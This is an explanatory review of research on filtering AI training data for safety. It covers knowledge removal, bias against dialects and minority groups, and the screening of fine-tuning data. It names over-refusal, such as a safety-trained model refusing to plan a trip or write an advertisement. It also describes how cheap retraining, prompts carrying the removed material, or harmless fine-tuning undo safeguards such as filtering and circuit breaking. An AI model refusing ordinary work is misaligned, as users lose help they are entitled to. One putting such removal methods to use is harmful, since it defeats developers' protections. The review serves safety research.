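*Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the fullest public test of filtering training data to remove knowledge. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the filtered models to lack knowledge of biology that could contribute to a weapon, and they measured this with the biology questions from WMDP, the test Chen and colleagues also used. These questions cover background knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself.

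The filter uses a list of about 6,000 technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the sensitive topics. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, can then check the rest and keep those about ordinary biology. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train a model.

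The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which contained more science and instructional text. The "weak" filter did the same to the pretraining documents but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. The keyword list alone therefore determined most of what was removed for both models. Keyword lists probably work better for this subject than for hate or self-harm, because specialised virology terms seldom appear in unrelated writing.

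Always picking the longest answer on the WMDP biology test scores 46%, so a model can beat chance without knowing the biology. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data scored at chance on that version and close to chance on the multiple-choice one.

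Tests of common sense, reading and non-biological subjects showed no clear loss overall, although EleutherAI reports slight drops in general knowledge with the strong filter. But even the unfiltered model was not an expert in biology. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full biology test, only a little above the score for always picking the longest answer.

Besides filtering, the researchers tried teaching a model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score. They suspect the false papers still made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

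#### Retraining on the removed subject

Keeping flagged content out of a model's training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Further training can easily undo their safety training. EleutherAI reports that earlier attempts to prevent this failed within several hundred training steps (updates of the model's parameters).

The researchers retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers like those the filter had targeted. The models learned some of the subject but still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which leaves the knowledge in place but trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes the forbidden subject. A little retraining on the papers undid the circuit breaking, and so did retraining on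 ordinary Wikipedia articles. Retraining the filtered models on the Wikipedia articles did not restore their knowledge of the subject.

Ten thousand training steps is far more than earlier safeguards withstood, but it is still inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. The filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of it, so a complete reversal would cost somewhat more, but they put the total at less than $100.

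Both estimates assume the person already has suitable papers. EleutherAI concedes that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and argues that the real obstacle is getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI therefore describes its models as resistant to tampering and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining on good data. The argument about data is more convincing for knowledge that only a few experts have than for anything already in published papers.

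Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Developers of biological models already filter training data as a safeguard. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering clearly weakened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

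Retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and used, by the usual estimate, less than half a percent of the computing power spent on pretraining. The effect of removing the sequences also varied widely between viruses, which the average doesn't show. Predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, became much worse, while those for the influenza family hardly changed.

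#### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt that was removed from its training data. EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts from the sensitive papers and had Claude write a question that each abstract would answer. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A RAG system that contained the right documents would have much the same effect.

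Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Using it with filtering gave the best protection across the tests, but none of the models withstood retraining combined with the open-book questions.

### Keeping a model from behaving badly

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on versions of the C4 web collection, each filtered at a different toxicity threshold. With stricter filters, the models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. An inverse filter, which removes the least toxic pages, gave the highest detection scores on every dataset, so it would have been the best choice for a company building a moderation tool.

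Strict filtering also hurt unrelated abilities. Removing the most toxic 24% of the collection lowered the average score on general questions by about 2%, while removing only the most toxic 2% made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the model may have scored lower because it had less training text. But a quality filter that removed 27% of the same collection raised the average by about 1%, so the kind of text removed evidently mattered as well as the amount.

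#### More toxic data, less toxic answers

The 2023 experiments measured how readily a model wrote toxic text after pretraining, but developers nearly always adjust a model's behaviour before releasing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic data makes that adjustment easier. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

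They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a written instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows Perspective API's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' output on one set of prompts.

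| Adjustment after pretraining | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before any adjustment, but less toxic after every adjustment. With steering, about 10% 4chan data gave the best results. Toxicity began to rise again above that level, and Li and colleagues advise against using as much as 25%.

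The bottom row makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because strong steering damaged its ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean model's. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since the damage was about the same. On these prompts, the 4chan model was still much less toxic, scoring 8.2 against 19.8. On a second set, it was slightly more toxic, at 14.3 against 13.3. Weak steering did little damage to either model, and the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets.

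Li and colleagues also tried 200 prompts designed to defeat safeguards. With strong steering, these succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts, which could be chance.

#### Deleting, rewriting and teaching

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting flagged text with more active uses of it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on versions of those pages treated in different ways. Every model then received ordinary safety training, and nearly all harmful requests failed afterward. On that evidence, how the pretraining data was treated hardly mattered.

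The differences appeared after further training on school mathematics problems. This data was harmless, but it undid much of the safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
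| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus essays explaining why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

One of the rewrites turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. In a further version of the experiment, the researchers marked unsafe passages with a warning token. As the trained model generated text, software compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to be followed by that token. This lowered the success rate to about 8%.

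Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest pages did badly because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. The five-point rise could also have come from their extremely strict filter, which dropped every page with even a slight risk and so removed a lot of harmless material along with the harmful. A developer who deletes only pages scored 4 or 5 might get a different result.

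Rewriting and refusals have benefits, but they may also make a model somewhat less useful. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes their finished model refusing to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and to write a nappy advertisement. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Beyond Safe Data* instead adds short reflections on safety to the pretraining text, much like the comments that Minder and colleagues used. This reduced the success rate of harmful prompts from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in one variant, before any later safety training.

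### Does a model need to know what to avoid?

Maini et al. and Li et al. give much the same explanation for their results, which is that a model must be able to represent harmful content internally before it can recognise and avoid it. Similarly, a child who hears a slur for the first time can repeat it without knowing that it is one.

Li and colleagues give this a more exact form. A language model represents far more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

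*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another concept. If toxicity is heavily entangled, pushing the model away from it also disturbs whatever shares its direction.

The researchers tested the idea in a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When one pattern was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others, and it became less entangled as they added more examples of it. They also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the internal activity of their 1-billion-parameter models. These classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate when the model's training data included 4chan. This average gain is small, but the best classifiers, which matter most for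 steering, improved more.

The 2023 detection results and the steering results both fit this explanation, but it can't be true of everything a developer might want a model to avoid. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model had almost no medical knowledge, yet it learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered model did. EleutherAI's filtered models could also fail at weapons-related biology without understanding it.

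EleutherAI suggests that the explanation applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model can pick up rudeness, or a habit of doing whatever the user asks, from almost any text, so deleting the worst examples leaves the tendency in place and removes material that would help the model recognise it. A laboratory procedure appears in relatively few documents, so a model trained without them has little else to learn it from. EleutherAI presents this as speculation. It accounts for most of the results so far, but none of these studies filtered one model for both kinds of content, which would test it more directly.

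A model may not need to read harmful text in its original form, even to learn safe behaviour. Maini and colleagues got large improvements by training on rewritten pages, refusals and essays, which cover the same subjects without repeating the worst material. Their results and Li's both indicate that leaving a subject out of training prepares a model poorly for questions about it. Neither set of results establishes how much of the raw text a model needs.

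### When to intervene

If a model benefits from learning about harmful subjects in a safe form, a developer also has to decide when to introduce that material. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares four schedules for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the data from *Safety Pretraining*. The researchers introduced the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of each model's 600 billion training tokens, or never. Until then, the models trained on safe text only.

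With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest at the end of pretraining, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After the further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the best result. The researchers suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world.

The ranking changed when they used the warning token to discard risky continuations. Starting immediately then worked best on the standard safety tests, probably because the model had longer to learn what the token meant. A developer therefore has to know how the finished model will generate text before choosing a schedule.

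The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the models that started earlier also saw more of the special safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. The researchers reply that more of this data did not consistently make a model safer. Second, none of the four schedules included raw unsafe text, at least as ordinary reading material. The poor result for safe text alone therefore shows that deletion did worse than deletion followed by teaching, but not whether it did worse than no filtering.

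The model trained only on safe text also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included the rewritten pages and refusals from the start. Their average scores across seven ability tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%.

Knowledge filtering seems to follow a simpler rule. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make removed knowledge harder to restore, cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering is less effective when it starts late in training. This is expected, because a model that has already learned a subject doesn't forget it when later training leaves out documents about it.

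### Image generators that stay unsafe

Image generators allow a cleaner test of deletion because researchers can vary the share of unsafe images while keeping nearly everything else the same. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter generator on up to 8 million images, usually ones made by other AI systems. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 meant to draw out unsafe images, and used a classifier to check the results.

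| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe, the original mixture | 20.6% |
| None flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged by the main classifier | 23.1% |

Removing unsafe images from the training data helped, with no measurable loss of image quality. But the generator still produced many unsafe images even after the researchers removed everything that any of four classifiers flagged. Missed images can't easily explain this, because only 1% of the images that passed the main classifier were flagged by at least two of the other three.

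Friedrich and colleagues think the generator makes unsafe images by combining things it learned from harmless ones. A model trained on pictures of kitchen knives, people and red paint has most of what it needs for a violent scene. Their results by category are consistent with this. Nudity and sexual content, which depend more on training with specific images, fell most clearly as the researchers removed unsafe images. Hate and self-harm, which depend more on context, showed no consistent relationship with the share of unsafe images.

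The four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the pictures from the model trained without flagged images, though some of those pictures may have been acceptable. Results from all four showed that more unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe whatever the training data, so a company that tested only everyday requests would have seen no benefit from filtering.

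The share of unsafe images mattered more than the number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 26.2% of outputs were unsafe when the collection had one million images, and 20.6% were unsafe when it had nearly eight million. A developer who can't find every unsafe image could therefore reduce their influence by adding more safe ones.

These results are compatible with Li's, because Li's models also became more toxic as the researchers added toxic data, until the models were steered or retrained. Friedrich and colleagues did not test whether a generator that had seen more unsafe images would respond better to later safety training. They did train their models further on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, which raised the cleanest model's unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, though that model remained safer than the others.

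Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings reduced the unsafe rate further than stricter filtering did, from 16.6% to 9.6%. If developers of image generators have limited time, they might do better to work on that component than to search for the last few unsafe images.

### Larger models and models that can search

Critics of knowledge filtering argue that it will become less effective as AI improves. A more capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses, or work out the missing parts from related science. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove much more biology and chemistry, which would make the model less useful to researchers and doctors. A model with a search tool could also look up whatever was left out of its training data.

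The evidence on model size favours filtering more than the critics expect. Like Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. When their protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On other proteins, the two improved by almost the same amount.

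But the filtered model still improved. A widening gap means that filtering holds back a larger model more, but that model may still know more about the forbidden subject than a small unfiltered one. Safety depends on how much help the finished model can give, and these experiments can't show how much that is for the leading models, which are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters. The evidence on retraining is also mixed. Larger protein models needed a greater share of their pretraining data to recover the lost ability, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models.

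The objection about search is harder to answer, because EleutherAI's own open-book test supports it. EleutherAI replies that if a model can find the information with a search tool, so can the person using it, so the model adds little. This reply was more persuasive when models mostly retrieved and summarised a page or two. Current agents can read dozens of documents, reconcile them and plan the next step, which helps a user much more than a list of links does.

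EleutherAI also recommends using filtering alongside other safeguards. A company that runs its own model can check conversations as they happen, and the model's lack of knowledge gives some protection when those checks fail. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the checks and connect a search tool, so filtering such a model's training data is most useful for information that is hard to find or that a user would not know to look for.

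A company that keeps control of its model can even benefit from the model's ability to learn from a prompt. EleutherAI suggests training the model without the sensitive material and putting that material in a separate library. The company could then give only vetted scientists access to the library.

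## Whose text disappears along with the harmful text?

Filters are much more likely to delete some kinds of harmless text by mistake than others. The kinds most at risk are pages that name minority groups, pages about sex and health, and writing in a dialect that the classifier's annotators did not know.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why trained classifiers learn to treat words for minority groups and features of their dialects as signs of toxicity. People aim a lot of abuse at minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in toxic comments. Annotators also mistake ordinary speech in an unfamiliar dialect for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to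 twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. When the researchers told annotators each tweet's likely dialect, the annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive.

Keyword lists have a similar effect, for example removing advice on contraception because it contains the word "sex".

### Early evidence from C4, GPT-2 and DALL·E 2

The best-known case is C4, the public web dataset. Its creators dropped every page containing any word on a list originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the dataset without that step and compared the two versions. The filter had cut the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million. The researchers also sorted the pages by dialect, using software trained on tweets and US census data. The filter had removed 42% of pages classed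 as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

If a filter removes a share *a* of a small group's pages and a share *b* of everyone else's, the group's share of the dataset is multiplied by about (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). Here *a* was 42% and *b* was 6.2%, so African American English's share fell to about 62% of its earlier level. It made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished dataset.

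Dodge and colleagues also grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a hand check of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage and dating.

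The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read C4 pages that the same software had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the software was least confident and only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The researchers also found that the list had removed some text that stereotyped Black speakers, as intended. But it made all 17 grammatical features they tracked rarer, including "he running" for "he is running", which has nothing to do with obscenity.

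Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White Mainstream English. They chose the web pages with the same unreliable software, so some of the filters may have been reacting to lists of rappers rather than to dialect.

#### What happens to the model

Xu and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, including further training on non-toxic comments and steering each word away from what a classifier rated as toxic. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. With one steering method, perplexity doubled on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Before any adjustment, perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English. Another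 method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

That last model was close to useless on the dialect, but no sensible developer would choose such a strong setting. None of the four methods filters pretraining data. Further training on non-toxic text comes closest, and it damaged the model's fluency less than the others did. The experiment is good evidence that biased toxicity labels can harm a model, but it doesn't show how much harm a pretraining filter does.

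OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* gives more direct evidence, from images. OpenAI trained one version of an earlier image generator on all the images and another on those left after filters had removed violent and sexual ones. When prompted with "a ceo", the version trained on all the images produced mostly men, and the one trained on filtered images produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

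OpenAI suggests that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* raises the same two possibilities for the later model. The two possibilities need different remedies, because even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of women than of men if women appeared in more of the sexual images. OpenAI had also set its thresholds low, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that didn't break any rule.

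### Seven filters on the same web pages

C4's word list is only one kind of filter. The fullest comparison of different kinds is *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026). The researchers first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. Few recent reports described their filters fully, so the researchers tested seven filters they could rebuild.

They ran the filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 pages. Software picked out people's names and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. They compared four groups, using "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

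| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
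| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The sexual word list removed sentences naming Western women almost twice as often as those naming Western men, and the relative gap was even larger for two of the three toxicity classifiers. Perspective removed too few sentences to compare the groups. For example, it removed 0.11% of the mentions of post-colonial women, or about six sentences per sample.

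The gap also barely changed the overall balance between men and women. Before any filtering, 78.5% of the mentions were of men and 21.5% were of women. The sexual word list lowered women's share only to 21.2%, while the quality filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, raised it to 24.7%. In practice the list would probably remove more text, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied it sentence by sentence, while C4's creators dropped the whole page if it contained one listed word. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the quality filters to whole documents, which partly explains why the figures for those filters are so much higher.

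Quality filters keep documents that resemble a trusted source, and they do a poor job of finding harmful text. The Wikipedia filter removed about 15% of the text but kept more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so the removal of abuse does not explain its heavier effect on men.

The study doesn't establish how many of the removed sentences were harmless. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so part of the gap came from the sexual filters working as intended. Other removals look like plain errors. One of the hate list's five most frequent matches was "married to", which appears in many ordinary biographies. The study also covers only English text about people well known enough to be in the database, and it didn't involve training a model on the filtered text.

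Quality filters can disproportionately remove text from groups that have nothing to do with abuse. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who ran them. Rules written for Gopher, an earlier language model, removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% from counsellors' sites. Pages that mostly show products have little continuous text, so the rules remove them more often. Removal rates varied less by region, with 26% for Northern Europe and 31% for Eastern Asia.

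#### Guardrail classifiers on the same kind of text

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) added three guardrail classifiers and looked for words describing groups as well as individual names. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. Both also flagged sentences about women more often than those about men.

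The researchers calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged, so they are not the rates at which the classifiers would flag ordinary web text. This can make comparisons between groups misleading. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The older filters flag 10 about the first group and 100 about the second, and a guardrail also flags 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100. The published rates would be 80% and 50%, although the second group would have lost far more sentences. The same problem affects the most striking result, that Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. A figure that high might also come from a few repetitive pages, such as advertisements.

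Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so neither figure measures ordinary precision. The individual cases are still convincing, such as a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts, which one classifier flagged.

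### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on short sentences that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences shared words with hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or profanity. The table gives results for a word list and two recent guardrail classifiers. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless sentences flagged, and the second is the share of hateful sentences missed.

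| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Dutch | 31% / 67% | 25% / 10% | 59% / 2% |
| Polish | 14% / 85% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

The word list's Hindi entries are in a different script from the Hindi sentences, so it matched none of them. Results on harmless sentences alone would therefore suggest that it treated Hindi speakers best. Qwen3Guard flagged about as much harmless text in Arabic as in English but missed seven times as much of the hate. An Arabic dataset filtered with it could lose acceptable pages and still keep most of the subtler abuse of minorities.

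A larger model didn't solve this. The researchers measured how often each system scored a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Between the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, the figure rose from 73% to 84% in English but only from 55% to 59% in Arabic, and it stayed at 54% in Hindi.

The harmless sentences were chosen to be difficult, and both guardrails were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so these error rates would overstate the errors on ordinary web pages. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds competing systems. Still, the error rates differ enough between languages to worry anyone who plans to use one classifier for all of them.

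Too little training data can also make a classifier overcautious. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guardrail that misses little harmful text in any language group but flags far more acceptable text in Indic and Southeast Asian languages than in others. Its developers attribute this to having less safety data in those languages. Developers therefore can't assume that a classifier will only miss harmful text, or only flag acceptable text, in a poorly covered language.

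### What can a developer do about it?

#### Check what the filter removed

The easiest check is to count how often each word appears before and after filtering. OpenAI did this for the captions of hundreds of millions of images in a few minutes. If the count for "woman" or "lesbian" falls sharply, the developer knows where to look, but somebody has to read some of the removed text to find out whether the filter was wrong.

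A simple random sample of the removed pages is a poor way to check whose text a filter removes. By Deas and colleagues' counts, the C4 list removed some 30 million pages, about 166,000 of them classed as African American English. A random 1,000 would include five or six of those, and probably only two or three would actually be in the dialect. A separate sample for each group works better. At two minutes a page, one person can read 200 pages in about seven hours. A smaller sample gives only a rough answer. For example, Dodge and colleagues' figure of 22% for pages mentioning "lesbian" comes from 50 pages, so the true share could be between about 13% and 35%.

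#### Measure error rates for each dialect

To measure missed abuse as well as false alarms, the developer needs a calibration set for each dialect, labelled by people who speak it. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 examples per dialect to detect that a dialect's rate is 20%, and about 800 to detect that it is 15%. For ten dialects and both kinds of error, the total is about 4,000 labelled examples to detect a 20% rate, or 16,000 to detect a 15% rate.

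Smaller tests will show gaps between dialects even where none exist. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in all ten dialects and the developer tests 100 examples of each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average. Native speakers also don't always agree on what is hateful. In French, annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

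A classifier may also flag dialect only because its spelling is unfamiliar. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of filters for image generators, tests for this by adding enough random typos to standard English to change the text's numerical representation as much as the dialect does. If the filter blocks the dialect version more often than the misspelled one, unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the difference. The test takes extra computing time but no extra labelling.

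#### Give the remaining text more weight

OpenAI compensated for filtering DALL·E 2's training data by giving more weight to the remaining images from groups that had lost a larger share. Suppose half the images in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images. Counting each remaining dog image twice during training restores the balance.

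To avoid having to list every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. If *p* is the estimated probability that it came from the unfiltered one, its weight is

*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

An image with a *p* of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their unfiltered values, and the model's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered version.

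The method takes fairly little compute, since it needs only a small classifier and one pass over the data. But it can't restore what the filter deleted. If only ten pages in a dialect survive, counting them ten times gives the model no new vocabulary and makes it more likely to memorise those pages. Violations that the filter missed can also gain weight, because they resemble the images it removed. OpenAI kept its second classifier simple so that it would recognise broad categories and not reproduce the filter's decisions. OpenAI's published results are for images, so a developer would have to test the method on text before relying on it.

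#### Use separate thresholds

A developer can also set a different threshold for each language. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. In each language, the developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores, so all nine lost the same share.

A filter that removes the same share of pages in every language can still be more accurate in some languages than in others. If 1% of the pages in one language are toxic and 10% in another, removing 5% of each would take out four harmless pages for every toxic one in the first language and leave half of the toxic pages in the second, even if the classifier ranked every page perfectly. Setting thresholds to equalise the false positive rate instead would require the labelled examples described above. The Apertus approach also needs training data for every language,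 and it does not filter toxic text in languages outside the nine.

Separate thresholds are harder to use for dialects because the software first has to recognise the dialect, and the detector used on C4 was wrong more often than right. A higher threshold would also let through more of the abuse written in that dialect, some of it aimed at the people who speak it. Where the classifier can barely distinguish abuse from ordinary speech, as in the Arabic tests, no threshold will both catch the abuse and keep the ordinary speech, so the developer has to get better training data or leave that text unfiltered.

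## Can fine-tuning data pass every check and still produce an unsafe model?

A fine-tuning dataset can pass every check and still make a model less safe, because the classifier judges one example at a time while the model learns from all of them together. This can happen even when a developer runs a capable language model over every example. Such a check would cost far too much on billions of web pages, but fine-tuning datasets are small enough to allow it. Tulu 3, the public collection that Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) set out to clean in *Follow the Gradient*, has 939,343 examples.

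### How developers and companies screen the data

Developers screening their own data can repair a flagged pair of request and response instead of deleting it.

Companies that fine-tune models for customers also have to check files they did not write. Microsoft's Azure service checks each uploaded file during import. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer pays nothing and gets a message listing the types of harm. Azure also tests the trained model before the customer can deploy it.

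Some legitimate datasets fail these checks. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a training job that failed because 70 lines set off the check for violence. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. The job failed even though the organisation had permission to change the content filters on a finished model.

In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer had run every example through OpenAI's Moderation API, which flagged none. OpenAI still rejected the whole file, with a message that "too many examples" broke its policies. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another customer got the same error with a public research dataset of political tweets. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer's dataset passed OpenAI's test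 of the trained model once and later failed it with the same settings. OpenAI then issued a fix. These individual complaints show that data can pass one of a company's checks and fail another, but not how often this happens.

### A harmful request with a good refusal

Suppose a dataset contains a request for help with secretly reading a partner's messages, and a response that declines, explains why this is abusive, and suggests how to raise the underlying worry. A developer would want to keep this pair because it teaches the model to refuse well. A classifier that reads the pair as one text may flag it for the request alone, as can also happen when scoring responses. If the pair is then filtered out, the model can't learn from it.

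The table shows what three kinds of check would do with this pair and some others, assuming that each check works as intended.

| Request and response | Pair as one text | Response alone | Response in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, good refusal | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| Harmful request, "Yes, that app should work" | Delete | Keep | Delete |
| Harmful request, full instructions | Delete | Delete | Delete |
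| Harmless request, needless refusal | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Only checking the response in context handles all three harmful requests correctly. Catching the needless refusal takes a separate check, as it does in scoring.

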